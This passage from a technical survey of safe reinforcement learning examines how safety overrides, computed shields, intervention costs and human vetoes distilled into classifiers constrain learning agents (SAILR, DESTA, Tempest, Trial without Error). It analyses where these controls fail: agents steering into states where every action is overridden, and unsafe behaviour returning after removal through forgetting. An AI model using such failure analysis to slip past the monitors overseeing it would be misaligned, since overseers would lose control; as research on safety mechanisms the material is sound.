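$$\bar V^{\pi'}\ \le\ \bar Q(d_0,\mu)+\frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar Q(d_0,\mu)$ is the critic's estimate for the backup policy at the start. (The published version also caps the numerator at $2\gamma$, which matters only when the bound is already useless.) A positive $\eta$ permits a little extra risk at every step, and these amounts add up, as they do for a shield without memory.

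With $\gamma=0.99$, dividing by $1-\gamma$ multiplies every error by 100. For the theorem to guarantee less than 1% extra risk, $\sigma$ and $\eta$ must add up to less than 0.0001. A critic that is wrong by up to 0.01 can have a $\sigma$ of 0.0199, which adds 1.99 to the bound, even though the risk itself cannot exceed 1. Wagener and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.08 or 0.2 in some experiments, which adds 8 or 20. A line in their proof gives a tighter bound, but even with a perfect critic and backup policy, it only limits the risk to 0.89 for the first threshold and 0.95 for the second. The theorem shows which quantities to make small, but only the experiments can provide evidence that SAILR is safe at these settings.

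The safety agent can reduce $\sigma$ by planning ahead with a model. If it plans $k$ steps and uses the critic only for later steps, $\sigma$ is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=0.99$, halving $\sigma$ takes 69 steps.

### Teaching the task agent to do without the override

SAILR is also designed to produce a task agent that is safe on its own, so it trains the task agent on an altered decision problem. Whenever the safety agent overrides an action, the task agent's record of the episode ends there, with a penalty $\tilde R$ in place of the reward. In the real environment, the backup policy then brings the system to safety. The altered problem has no constraint or cost budget, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it.

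The best policy in the altered problem never triggers an override. In every safe state, the action with the lowest estimated risk passes the check, because its risk is at most that of the backup policy. The task agent can therefore always continue without an override. Continuing never lowers its total reward, because the theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

This argument fails if the safety agent can block every action in some state. Suppose a robot can stand still for no reward, or earn 1 by walking into a dead end where the safety agent overrides whatever it proposes. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a penalty of −1, walking in is worth $1-0.9=0.1$, so the best policy walks in. Once the designer removes the safety agent, that policy ends in a violation every time. A penalty of −2 would solve this case. But if the robot collects its reward at once and reaches the dead end ten steps later, the discounted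 penalty is only about −0.7, and the best policy still walks in. Wagener and colleagues show that any fixed penalty fails if the corridor to the dead end is long enough. The task agent must therefore have some action of its own that the safety agent would allow in every state where the safety agent might intervene, even if the backup is an external device such as a kill switch.

For a trained policy $\hat\pi$ that falls short of the best possible return in the altered problem by at most $\varepsilon$, Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds that hold without the override, for a penalty of −1:

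$$\bar V^{\hat\pi}\le \bar Q(d_0,\mu)+\frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon,\qquad V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P_{\mathcal G}(\pi^*)+\varepsilon .$$

The first bound, which limits risk, adds $\varepsilon$ to the training bound because a policy that has not learned perfectly may still propose actions that the safety agent would have blocked. This $\varepsilon$ can be large. With $\gamma=0.99$, returns can reach 100, so a policy that falls short by 0.5, or half a percent of that maximum, may carry an extra risk of 0.5.

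The second bound limits the reward lost compared with any other policy $\pi^*$, such as the best safe one. $P_{\mathcal G}(\pi^*)$ is the probability that the safety agent would override that policy at some point, again with later steps counting less. If this probability is 0.05, the bound allows a loss of up to 10 out of 100. Reward is lost because the task agent cannot explore past an override, so it never finds the rewards beyond it.

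A larger penalty tightens the risk bound, which divides $\varepsilon$ by the penalty's size, but it also increases the permitted loss of reward. In tests on a simulated runner, larger penalties made the trained policies safer and lowered their returns.

### SAILR on two simulated robots

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two tasks. In one, a point-shaped robot earned reward for moving fast along a circle of radius 5 but had to stay within 2.5 units of the centre line, so it could never complete the circle. In the other, the half-cheetah, a simulated runner, earned reward for speed but had to keep one part of its body between two heights. They compared SAILR with constrained policy optimisation, with an algorithm that adjusts a penalty during training, and with a version of that algorithm that also filters actions through a learned critic. They ran each method with ten random seeds on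 the first task and eight on the second.

SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than these methods on both tasks. After the override was removed, its policies did better than the others on the point robot and about as well as constrained policy optimisation on the half-cheetah.

The theory treats the environment's dynamics as unknown, but most of the tested safety agents used a dynamics model. The exception, a neural-network critic for the point robot, learned from ten million data points spread evenly over the robot's states and actions. The researchers produced each point by placing the robot in a state, executing an action and then braking. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot many of these trials would be safety violations, in addition to those counted during training.

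The critics also used a modified cost, which for the point robot began to rise half a unit before the boundary. With the original cost, which registers only the violation itself, SAILR was both safe during training and successful afterwards only when it had an exact model of the robot. When the model assumed half the robot's true mass, violations accumulated during training and returns fell. With the modified cost and the same wrong mass, there were far fewer violations. SAILR's good results therefore depend heavily on a safety margin that the theory does not require.

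On the half-cheetah, one safety agent predicted the height of the body part one step ahead and ended the episode if the height would leave a slightly narrowed range. This prevented every violation during training, but the trained policies were consistently unsafe without the safety agent. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the runner reached states where every action would trigger the override, as in the dead end above. A safety agent that planned 16 steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe on their own. Training runs with this agent took 24 hours each on 64-core servers.

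### DESTA's game and the charge for intervening

DESTA (Distributive Exploration Safety Training Algorithm) does not assume a backup policy. Mguni and colleagues compare its safety agent to a reflex, such as the one that takes over an animal's breathing and circulation when it dives. The agent must learn its reflexes from a cost signal, without a model of the environment or a list of unsafe states.

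At each step, the task agent proposes an action $a_t$ and the safety agent has an alternative $b_t$ ready. A *switching policy*, which belongs to the safety agent, decides which of them to execute. Let $u_t$ be the executed action, and let $I_t$ be 1 if the safety agent overrides and 0 otherwise. The two agents maximise different totals:

$$\text{task agent: } \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,u_t)\Big],\qquad \text{safety agent: } \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(-L(s_t,u_t)-c\,I_t\big)\Big].$$

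$R$ is the task reward, $L$ is the safety cost, and $c$ is the intervention cost, a positive constant. Without $c$, the safety agent would incur no penalty for controlling the system all the time, and the task agent would never act.

Suppose the next node on a route costs 100 with probability 0.5, and an override would avoid it. The expected cost of letting the task agent continue is 50, so the override is worthwhile if $c$ is below 50, ignoring discounting. Mguni and colleagues set $c$ to 5 in such an environment, so the safety agent could use up to nine overrides to avoid one such node and still reduce its expected total cost.

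The intervention cost also determines which dangers the safety agent ignores. With $c=5$, the best safety agent does not override a proposal to avoid a node that incurs a cost of 100 with probability 0.04, because the override reduces the expected cost by only 4. If the route has 20 such nodes and each needs its own override, the agent allows them all, and the chance of at least one violation is 56%. If a single override at an earlier fork would avoid all 20, it reduces the expected cost by 80, so the agent intervenes. The intervention cost therefore limits how much expected harm the safety agent will accept to save one override, but it does not limit the total expected harm as a cost budget does.

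To plan ahead in this way, the safety agent needs the value $v(s)$ of each state, meaning the best total it can expect from there on. The value of overriding now is

$$\mathcal M v(s)=-L(s,b)-c+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,b)\,v(s'),$$

and the Bellman operator, the rule that updates the value of a state from the values of its successors, takes the better of the two options:

$$Tv(s)=\max\Big\{\mathcal M v(s),\ -L(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big\}.$$

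Here $a$ is a proposal drawn from the task agent's policy. The safety agent should override when the first term is at least as large as the second. At the node in the example, with nothing further ahead, the terms are −5 and −50. (Mguni and colleagues print both formulas with the task reward $R$ in place of $-L$, but they describe the terms as streams of safety costs, which agrees with the safety agent's objective.)

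### What the theorems leave out

Mguni and colleagues prove that applying $T$ repeatedly converges to the safety agent's best value. Each application shrinks the remaining error by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so reducing the error a hundredfold takes at most about 460 applications when $\gamma=0.99$. They prove that a form of Q-learning also converges. A third theorem shows that, for critics that are weighted sums of fixed features, the final error is at most $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times the smallest error such a critic could achieve, a factor of about 7 when $\gamma=0.99$.

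The theorems hold for every task policy $\pi$, provided that $\pi$ stays fixed while the safety agent learns. A fixed task agent is part of the safety agent's environment, and letting the proposed action pass is one more action the safety agent can choose. The safety agent therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process, for which convergence is a standard result. Alshiekh and colleagues applied the same idea in reverse by treating a fixed shield as part of the task agent's environment.

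The third theorem explicitly assumes a process whose statistics stay constant over time. This assumption fails if the task agent keeps learning, because the safety agent's environment then keeps changing. The theorems therefore support adding DESTA to a finished policy, one of the two uses that Mguni and colleagues propose, but they do not establish convergence for the other, in which both agents learn together. They also do not limit the number of violations during or after training, whereas SAILR's training bound holds for every task policy, including one that changes from step to step.

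The implementation also differs from the theory. The theory derives the switching policy by comparing the two values in the Bellman operator, but Mguni and colleagues found that learning the values and the switching policy at the same time was unstable. They therefore train three separate policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm: one for the task, one for the safety agent's actions and one for the switch. The switching policy's reward is $-L$ at each step, minus $c$ for each override. One formula in the paper gives $c$ the opposite sign, which would reward the safety agent for intervening, but the objective and the algorithm listing treat $c$ as a penalty.

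The paper describes a switching policy that observes both proposed actions before it decides, but in the listing the policy decides from the state alone, which makes it less selective. Suppose the task agent proposes a harmless action half the time and the dangerous node from the example the other half. The average cost of letting its proposals pass is 25. With $c=5$, a switching policy that cannot see the proposal does best to override every proposal, including the harmless ones. With $c=30$, it does best never to override, even though replacing a dangerous proposal would avoid a cost of 50.

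The task agent's reward includes neither the safety cost nor the intervention cost. This gives the task agent no reason to avoid proposing a dangerous shortcut, so the safety agent has to stay in place after training. SAILR instead penalises the task agent for each override so that it can eventually act alone.

### When both agents learn at once

Suppose a task agent crashes on 30% of its trips down a narrow corridor. With a crash cost of 100 and an override cost of $c=5$, the safety agent learns to stop it at the entrance. The task agent then learns to steer better elsewhere, and its crash risk in the corridor falls to 2%. The expected crash cost of letting it through is now 2, which is less than the cost of an override. But the safety agent's estimate is based on the earlier policy, and it gets no new data from the corridor unless it sometimes lets the task agent in. Two agents that each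 learn correctly about the other's past behaviour can therefore settle on a poor pair of policies, or keep adapting to each other without settling.

Few general results exist for such pairs. DESTA sets up a game whose players have different but not directly opposed goals, and Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, still describe extending single-learner theory to these games as challenging. They prove error bounds for games in which one player leads and the other responds, under a condition on how the policies change, and believe these are the first finite-time guarantees of their kind.

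The order in which the agents learn can change the result as well as the speed of learning. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) discusses an agent trained against a second agent that disturbs it. If the second agent fully learns its best response before each update of the first, the pair solves a leader-follower game. If both update at the same rate, they solve a different game with a different solution. DESTA trains its agents concurrently, so a theorem that assumes the safety agent has fully adapted to its partner does not describe the policies the two agents learn.

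Some later designs have the two agents learn at different speeds or train them one after the other. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) run Q-learning on two timescales. The safety agent learns on the fast timescale and the task agent on the slow one, so the task agent changes little while the safety agent learns. They prove that their algorithms converge and test them in a grid world and on a simulated car that drives to a goal. The proof closes the gap that DESTA's theorems leave open, but for a different formulation of the problem, and safety violations can still occur before the algorithms converge.

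*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) completely separates safety training from task training. Each of two competing robots first learns a safety filter by training against an adversary. The task policy then trains with the finished filter in place, so the task agent learns in an environment that no longer shifts. The same filter stays on in deployment. The paper proves that this separation need not make a robot easier for its opponent to exploit, provided that both players are safety-aware. The proof assumes perfect filters, which leave every safe action unchanged, but learned filters only approximate them.

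Like DESTA, *RECREG* (2026) trains a task policy and a backup policy simultaneously. The task agent acts freely within a safe region, where the backup policy could still keep the risk low enough, and the backup policy takes over otherwise. *RECREG* estimates this region with a model or, in a model-free version, from experience. It gives convergence and optimality guarantees for the task policy, which DESTA lacks. The method depends on how reliably the safety agent can tell whether it is still inside the safe region. Early in learning, it may wrongly permit unsafe actions, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

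*SafeMCP* (2026) applies the leader-follower idea to language-model agents. A safety model moves first and restricts the actions available to the agent, much as a pre-shield does. The paper proves that this game has an equilibrium when the set of actions is finite. This is weaker than a proof of convergence, because it doesn't show that training will find the equilibrium.

### Learning safety from violations

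Like any learner without outside information, DESTA's safety agent cannot prevent the first violations. The intervention cost $c$ makes this worse. Before the safety agent has encountered any harm, letting a proposal pass appears to carry no penalty, while an override carries a penalty of $c$, so it first learns not to intervene.

A safety agent takes longer to find rare dangers. At a node that incurs a cost of 100 with probability 0.05, the break-even point for $c=5$, the agent has about an even chance of seeing no cost in its first 13 visits. Some designs use earlier training instead. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), a teacher already trained in another highway environment intervenes for the learner. SAILR relies on a backup policy and a critic prepared in advance.

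### DESTA's experiments

Mguni and colleagues compared DESTA with six single-policy methods: the standard algorithms SAC, PPO and TRPO, versions of PPO and TRPO with an adjustable penalty, and constrained policy optimisation.

The first environment, Shortest Safe Route, is a one-way network of nodes. Each step subtracts 5 points of reward, and reaching the goal adds 100. The shortest route crosses an unsafe zone where each node incurs a safety cost of 100 with probability 0.5. The shortest safe route takes six steps, so the best safe return is 70. Over five random seeds, DESTA learned the safe route and reached a return of 70 faster than the other methods, which tended to cross the unsafe zone for its higher reward.

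This result is weaker evidence against penalties than it may seem. A route through an unsafe node takes at least two steps, so it can gain at most 20 points over the safe route, while the node adds an average safety cost of 50. A learner would have no reason to take that route if the full safety cost were subtracted from its reward. For plain SAC, PPO and TRPO, the researchers subtracted a scaled version of the cost. Either the scaling made the penalty too small or these methods had not finished learning. The result does show the advantage of a safety agent that never has to weigh harm against reward, since nobody has to choose that scale, although somebody still has to choose $c$.

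In the same environment, they tested two task agents that already had some skill. One used Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, and did not take safety into account. With a safety agent added, it clearly outperformed the six comparison methods, although a version of DESTA that learned everything from scratch did almost as well. The other was an unsafe SAC policy trained on the reward alone. After a round of DESTA training, it solved the task safely and quickly. These tests come closest to the setting of the theorems, at least when the task agent stays fixed, as the Dijkstra agent does.

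The second environment was Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. The game has no safety rule, so Mguni and colleagues counted a violation when the craft drifted beyond a fixed horizontal distance from the centre. A crash within that distance did not count. They set $c$ to 0.5 and again used five seeds, with 32 evaluation episodes every 1,000 steps. DESTA achieved the best score and the lowest safety cost in evaluation, and its average cost per step stayed below that of the other methods throughout training. They credit this partly to the safety agent acting deterministically, without the random variation a task agent needs for exploration. They report no run with a randomised safety agent, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of acting deterministically from that of the override itself.

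The third, Frozen Lake, is a grid world with a reward of 100 at the goal, a penalty of 1 for each visit to an unsafe cell and a safety cost of 10 for each visit to a dangerous one. The task agent received the goal reward only 70% of the time. This noise does not affect DESTA's safety agent, which learns only from safety costs. With $c=0.1$, DESTA solved the task faster than the other methods and at the lowest safety cost. A map of its overrides over 1,000 training episodes shows many in the upper left of the grid, near dangerous cells. At the first step, it moved the task agent to the right because the equally rewarding way down led into danger. Mguni and colleagues do not state the number of seeds for this test.

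None of the six comparison methods has a separate safety agent. The experiments therefore support using an override on these small tasks, but they cannot show whether the game and the intervention cost work better than a simpler rule for when to override.

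## Experiments with computed shields in grid worlds and games

If a shield's model is correct, a proof rules out violations or limits their probability, so experiments mainly measure how long the shield takes to compute, whether the task agent learns faster or slower with it, and how much reward the task agent gives up.

### The first tests

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on a robot in two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. The shields for the grid worlds, the car and the tank each took 2 seconds or less to compute on a desktop computer.

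In both grid worlds, the robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall. The 9-by-9 grid also contained four bombs, and the robot could not stay on one for more than two consecutive steps. In the 15-by-9 grid, it had to avoid an opponent that circled the centre. The robot used Q-learning and received a penalty for each violation. Only robots without a shield had negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster.

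Part of this speed came from extra updates. The robot could submit a ranking of up to three actions, and the shield executed the first safe one. The robot then updated its estimates for the rejected actions as well as the executed one, making up to four updates per step. In the 15-by-9 grid, only the robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the best path. Shielded robots that proposed one action at a time, or received penalties for overrides, were just as safe but settled on a worse path. In the 9-by-9 grid, a shielded robot and an unshielded robot without a large penalty for unsafe actions both reached the maximum reward, but an unshielded robot with that penalty never did.

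The car had to drive clockwise around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. It moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. It learned from its position and heading, using a deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates Q-values). The shield's only input was which side of the car, if any, was within 60 pixels of a wall. This was enough because a car heading straight for a wall can turn parallel to it in 12 steps, moving less than 25 pixels closer. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

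In Seaquest, a submarine picks up divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield enforced that rule and stopped the submarine from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. It prevented every violation of these two rules but left the task agent's performance unchanged. The task agent learned from screen images alone, whereas the shield received the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the game's simulator. A real submarine would need reliable sensors for all three.

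In the water tank, both Q-learning and a related algorithm called SARSA found the best policy with and without a shield, but much sooner with one.

A shield's benefit for learning can continue after the shield is removed. Carr and colleagues trained agents on tasks with hidden states and rare rewards, and switched the shield off after 1,000 episodes. These agents continued to earn more reward than agents that had never had a shield, because they had experienced the rare reward. The effect was stronger when the researchers phased the shield out, lowering the probability of applying it from 1 to 0. Without the shield, however, the safety guarantee no longer applied.

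### How far ahead a game shield can look

In larger games, a shield can often look only a limited number of steps ahead. Jansen and colleagues gave Pac-Man a shield with a ten-step horizon. Average scores were much higher with the shield, and Pac-Man learned faster because fewer games ended early. Against three or four ghosts, however, ten steps were too few to keep the ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man before the game ended. In a simulated warehouse, they shielded only the crossings nearest the exit, and the score rose as they increased the number of shielded crossings from two to eight.

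In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, a trained agent with a 15-step shield won 96 of 100 games of Snake, while an agent trained and run without a shield won 54. The setup favours the shield, though, because the task agent's only input was the distance to the next apple, so it could not have learned to avoid obstacles by itself.

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) adds a shield to trained Atari agents without retraining them. Looking five steps ahead was enough to remove all violations of the rules that need little foresight. But the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps. A game with six actions has 7,776 possible sequences of five actions, and each further step multiplies that number by six. One rule in Bowling would require looking hundreds of frames ahead.

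### Two delivery drones

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes two demonstrations in which a drone learns to deliver a package in a grid world. Both use pre-shields and a version of the learning algorithm PPO that accepts a list of forbidden actions. The drone earns a reward at its destination, receives a penalty for a collision and loses a little reward with every step.

In one demonstration, the drone shares the grid with a second drone. The shield is computed on the assumption that the second drone is trying to collide with the first, so the guarantee holds however the second drone behaves. In results averaged over five runs, the unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions and collected about as much reward as the shielded one. The shielded drone never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time, because the shield had already solved the difficult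 part.

In the other demonstration, wind can blow the drone into buildings. In every cell, there is a 5% chance that the wind will push the drone in a direction specific to that cell. Each shield permits an action only if the risk of crashing within the next 20 steps is at most its threshold, which is 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations during training. But the drones with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than both the drone with a threshold of 0 and the drone without a shield.

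The difference in reward came from the routes. The unshielded drone took the shortest and narrowest route, with a relatively high risk of hitting a building. The two shields that allowed some risk let the drone fly between the buildings but made it keep slightly further away from them. The zero-risk shield forced it to fly all the way around the buildings, and the extra steps reduced its reward.

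A shield with a threshold of zero blocks an action even if a crash is very unlikely. Suppose that at one point on the short route, the drone would crash only if two gusts in a row pushed it towards a building. The probability of this is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. That is well below 3% but above zero, so the zero-risk shield blocks the route.

The faster learning has a similar explanation. The shields that permitted some risk removed the most dangerous routes from the search but kept a short one, whereas a drone that must take a long detour probably needs more attempts before it first reaches the goal. This result depends on the map, since a threshold of zero would have had no disadvantage if the shortest route had carried no risk.

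### Tempest

The shields for both drones came from Tempest, a program that computes shields for probabilistic environments. Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues (*TEMPEST*, 2021) built it on Storm, an existing program that calculates the probabilities of events in models of such environments. The user describes the environment in a modelling language and specifies a threshold and a requirement, such as avoiding a crash for the next 14 steps. Tempest returns a table of the permitted actions in each state.

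Pranger and colleagues computed shields that keep a warehouse robot from colliding with other robots, using models with 5,184 to 186,624 states. The number of states rises steeply with each added moving object. For example, in a warehouse with 400 positions, two robots can be arranged in 160,000 ways and three robots in 64 million.

Connecting Tempest to a learning program previously required custom code to read these tables. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* introduces TempestPy, which connects Tempest to standard learning software in Python, and tests it in two grid worlds with five runs per setting. In one, an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava and slips north or south with probability 0.1, depending on the tilt of the tile. With risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent reached a high reward early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. In the other,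 the agent must reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. With a threshold of 0, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture. Without a shield, it never learned to avoid the adversary, unlike the unshielded delivery drone, which learned to avoid its opponent.

### Learning the probabilities during training

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests a shield that updates its estimates of the transition probabilities every 1,000 training episodes. The paper uses five environments with 202 to 2,000 states and repeats each run 100 times. It compares this adaptive shield with an unshielded agent that receives penalties for violations, and with an "oracle" shield computed from the true probabilities. By default, the adaptive shield permits an action if the estimated risk over the next 100 steps is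 at most 5%, assuming the worst probabilities that fit the data.

In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many training violations as the oracle shield, but it could greatly reduce reward. In an environment where the agent visits checkpoints close to a gravity well, the final unshielded policy earned 30.35 but crashed in 99.2% of episodes. With the oracle shield, the policy earned 19.86 and crashed in 4.5%. With the adaptive shield, it crashed in about 4% but earned only 8.27.

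The result also depended heavily on how far ahead the shield looked. In the crossroads environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. The table shows each final policy's reward and probability of a violation.

| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: violation | Gravity well: reward | Gravity well: violation |
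|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At the crossroads, a shield with a lookahead of up to 75 steps was no better than no shield, because it let the agent enter the dangerous road. At the gravity well, a longer lookahead reduced both crashes and reward.

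In a simulation where an aircraft has to avoid another plane, the final policy had an 8.3% chance of a violation, above the 5% threshold. The other plane changes altitude at random, so the shield needed a lot of data to predict it. Most of the time, no action met the threshold, and the shield fell back on the actions that seemed least risky. These tended to be familiar actions, whose risk estimates were more precise, so the shield could keep the agent on a mediocre route and leave a better one unexplored.

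To counteract this, the agent ignores the shield when it explores. At each step, it has a 5% chance of picking a random action, which may be one the shield would block. With exploration restricted to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two environments, the gravity well and one where an ant has to get past a predator. Ignoring the shield therefore leads to some violations during training, but it gives the agent more information.

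Updating the shield also disrupted learning. In three environments, the reward dropped after the first update, because the new shield permitted very different actions and the agent had to adapt. No update interval worked best everywhere. At the gravity well, updating every 250 episodes led to no violations but a reward of −2.32, while updating every 2,000 episodes raised the reward to 12.92 and the violation probability to 8.2%.

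### Rules for one step, experience for the rest

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, need no map of the possible transitions. They write safety rules that cover only the next step and train a safety critic to extend them to whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next intersection. If $o$ is a manoeuvre and $\beta(s')$ is the probability that it ends in state $s'$, the critic learns

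$$P(\text{safe}\mid s,o)=\mathbb E\Big[P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\big(\beta(s')+(1-\beta(s'))\,P(\text{safe}\mid s',o)\big)\Big].$$

The rules provide the first factor, and the critic estimates the rest from experience. For example, if each of a manoeuvre's three steps is safe with probability 0.9, the whole manoeuvre is safe with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. The estimate covers only the manoeuvre, so it excludes a danger that begins just after the intersection.

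The shield multiplies the probability of choosing each manoeuvre by its estimated safety and rescales the results to sum to one. If the task agent is equally likely to choose two manoeuvres with estimated safety of 0.9 and 0.1, it still chooses the dangerous one a tenth of the time.

Ascari and colleagues tested the method on two city maps with ten random seeds. On the larger map, a critic trained in advance kept violations during task training close to zero, although collecting data for that critic can involve violations. A critic that learned alongside the task agent reduced violations by 87% compared with the same learner without a shield, and by 83% compared with a learner that adjusts a penalty during training. On the smaller map, the car repeated its previous action with probability 0.3 instead of taking the new one, so it had to turn away from pedestrians early. The shielded agents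 again had far fewer violations than the alternatives and quickly learned the best policy.

### Correct models and the cost of building them

Most of these experiments gave the shield correct information about the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues used an exact model of their grid worlds. TempestPy generated its models from the same files that defined the test environments. The adaptive shield started with the true map of transitions, and Ascari and colleagues assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors. The results are good evidence that shields prevent violations and often speed up learning when their models are right, but they cannot show how often an engineer's model of a real machine would be right.

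*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) tests shields in a driving simulator. The shield used a cautious model that matched the simulator most of the time, which was enough to enforce the safety rules in the tests. But such a model needs manual tuning for each application and can make the car too cautious. The paper calls the reliance on a predefined model a fundamental limitation and questions whether shields that treat every possible event as certain are viable for driving.

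Shield designers acknowledge other drawbacks. A shield can speed up learning, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that it can also slow learning, because experience of unsafe states can help an agent generalise. A restrictive shield may also keep the agent from finding the best policy, and a post-shield's corrections can interfere with learning. Computing a shield for a realistic environment may be difficult even after the designer has removed everything irrelevant to safety.

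According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, many reinforcement learning practitioners don't know the modelling languages that shield synthesis requires, and choosing what to leave out of a model takes considerable expertise. TempestPy automates model building only for its own grid worlds, and Tempest still has to list every state individually, which limits it to small models. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method, but consider it unavoidable wherever the safe actions depend on the state.

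## Experiments with human vetoes and programmed instructors

A person can veto a dangerous action without writing a model of the environment. However, a deep reinforcement learning agent may need millions of steps to learn a simple game, too many for a person to watch. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person block an agent's dangerous actions for a few hours, then trained a classifier on those decisions to take the person's place.

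### Handing the veto to a classifier

The experiments used three Atari games, and the researchers declared one event in each game a catastrophe. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the normal game. In Space Invaders, it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level.

Each run had three phases.

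1. *Human oversight.* For about four and a half hours, a person watched a new task agent play a slowed-down version of the game. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person blocked it. The game executed a safe action instead, and the agent received a penalty in place of the reward.
2. *Training the classifier.* The researchers paused the game and trained a neural network to predict from the screen and the proposed action whether the person would block it. They set the threshold for blocking low, accepting some false alarms so as to miss as few catastrophes as possible.
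3. *Automatic oversight.* The game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours, with the classifier blocking actions. The classifier stayed on permanently and did not learn any further.

The classifier did not have to learn which action to substitute. In Pong, the replacement was always "up", and in Space Invaders, it was the agent's own action without the shot. In Road Runner, the agent chose again until the classifier accepted its action. The action with the lowest danger score was always available, so the agent could not get stuck.

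Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the human and then the classifier in control, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths continued but fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. An early version of the Road Runner classifier failed late in training on cases unlike its examples, and correcting errors in its labels cut deaths by a factor of 20.

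The researchers also reused the Pong classifier with agents that had different network designs or learning algorithms. It blocked every catastrophe, even for an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Pong is an easy test of reuse, though, because the danger depends only on the paddle's position and next move.

### Why penalties were not enough

Saunders and colleagues compared this arrangement with a reward penalty alone. The comparison agent started under the same human oversight, but afterwards nothing blocked its actions, and it received a penalty for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so no reward could make up for a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, the penalty could not be that large because the learning algorithm reduced every reward to +1 or −1. The penalised agents caused far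 fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games.

To find out why, the researchers counted how often a trained Pong agent proposed a catastrophic action that the classifier then had to block. The agent could have made these proposals by chance, since it picked its actions at random according to learned probabilities, or further learning could have been damaging what it already knew. While learning continued, the agent made 0.012 such proposals per episode. The rate was higher, at 0.079, when the agent always chose its most probable action. With learning switched off, the rate fell to 0.003 when the agent picked at random and to zero when it always chose its most probable action.

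Most of the repeated attempts therefore came from *catastrophic forgetting*, a neural network's tendency to lose old knowledge as it learns from new data. Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, it stops gathering experience of the penalty there. Each update still changes the weights that make it avoid the zone, until it tries the action again. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

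A long safe record is thus a poor reason to remove the override from an agent that is still learning. The classifier does not have this problem because its weights stay fixed. The result suggests that methods such as SAILR, which aim for a task agent that is safe by itself, should stop the agent's learning before it acts alone.

### Dangers that a last-moment veto can avert

All three catastrophes were *locally avoidable*, meaning that changing the action just beforehand could prevent them. For example, a Pong paddle about to enter the forbidden zone only had to move up. The overseer therefore did not have to play the game well, but did have to recognise an imminent catastrophe and know one action that would avert it.

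Many dangers can't be averted at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong can result from a mistake hundreds of frames earlier, and by the time the ball is about to pass the paddle, the agent may have no action that would stop it. Similarly, the parking car may be unable to avoid a crash once it is too close to the wall to stop.

For such dangers, the overseer has to judge whether catastrophe can still be avoided from a given state. A computed shield gets this information from its winning region. A human would need skill at the task, and the classifier would have to learn that skill from the human's decisions. The zero-catastrophe results do not show that the classifier could learn it. Saunders and colleagues also note that the method cannot be used for inherently fast tasks, because a person needs time to react.

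### What the labels cost

The time a person must spend watching depends on how often the agent attempts a catastrophe:

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, for a total of about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

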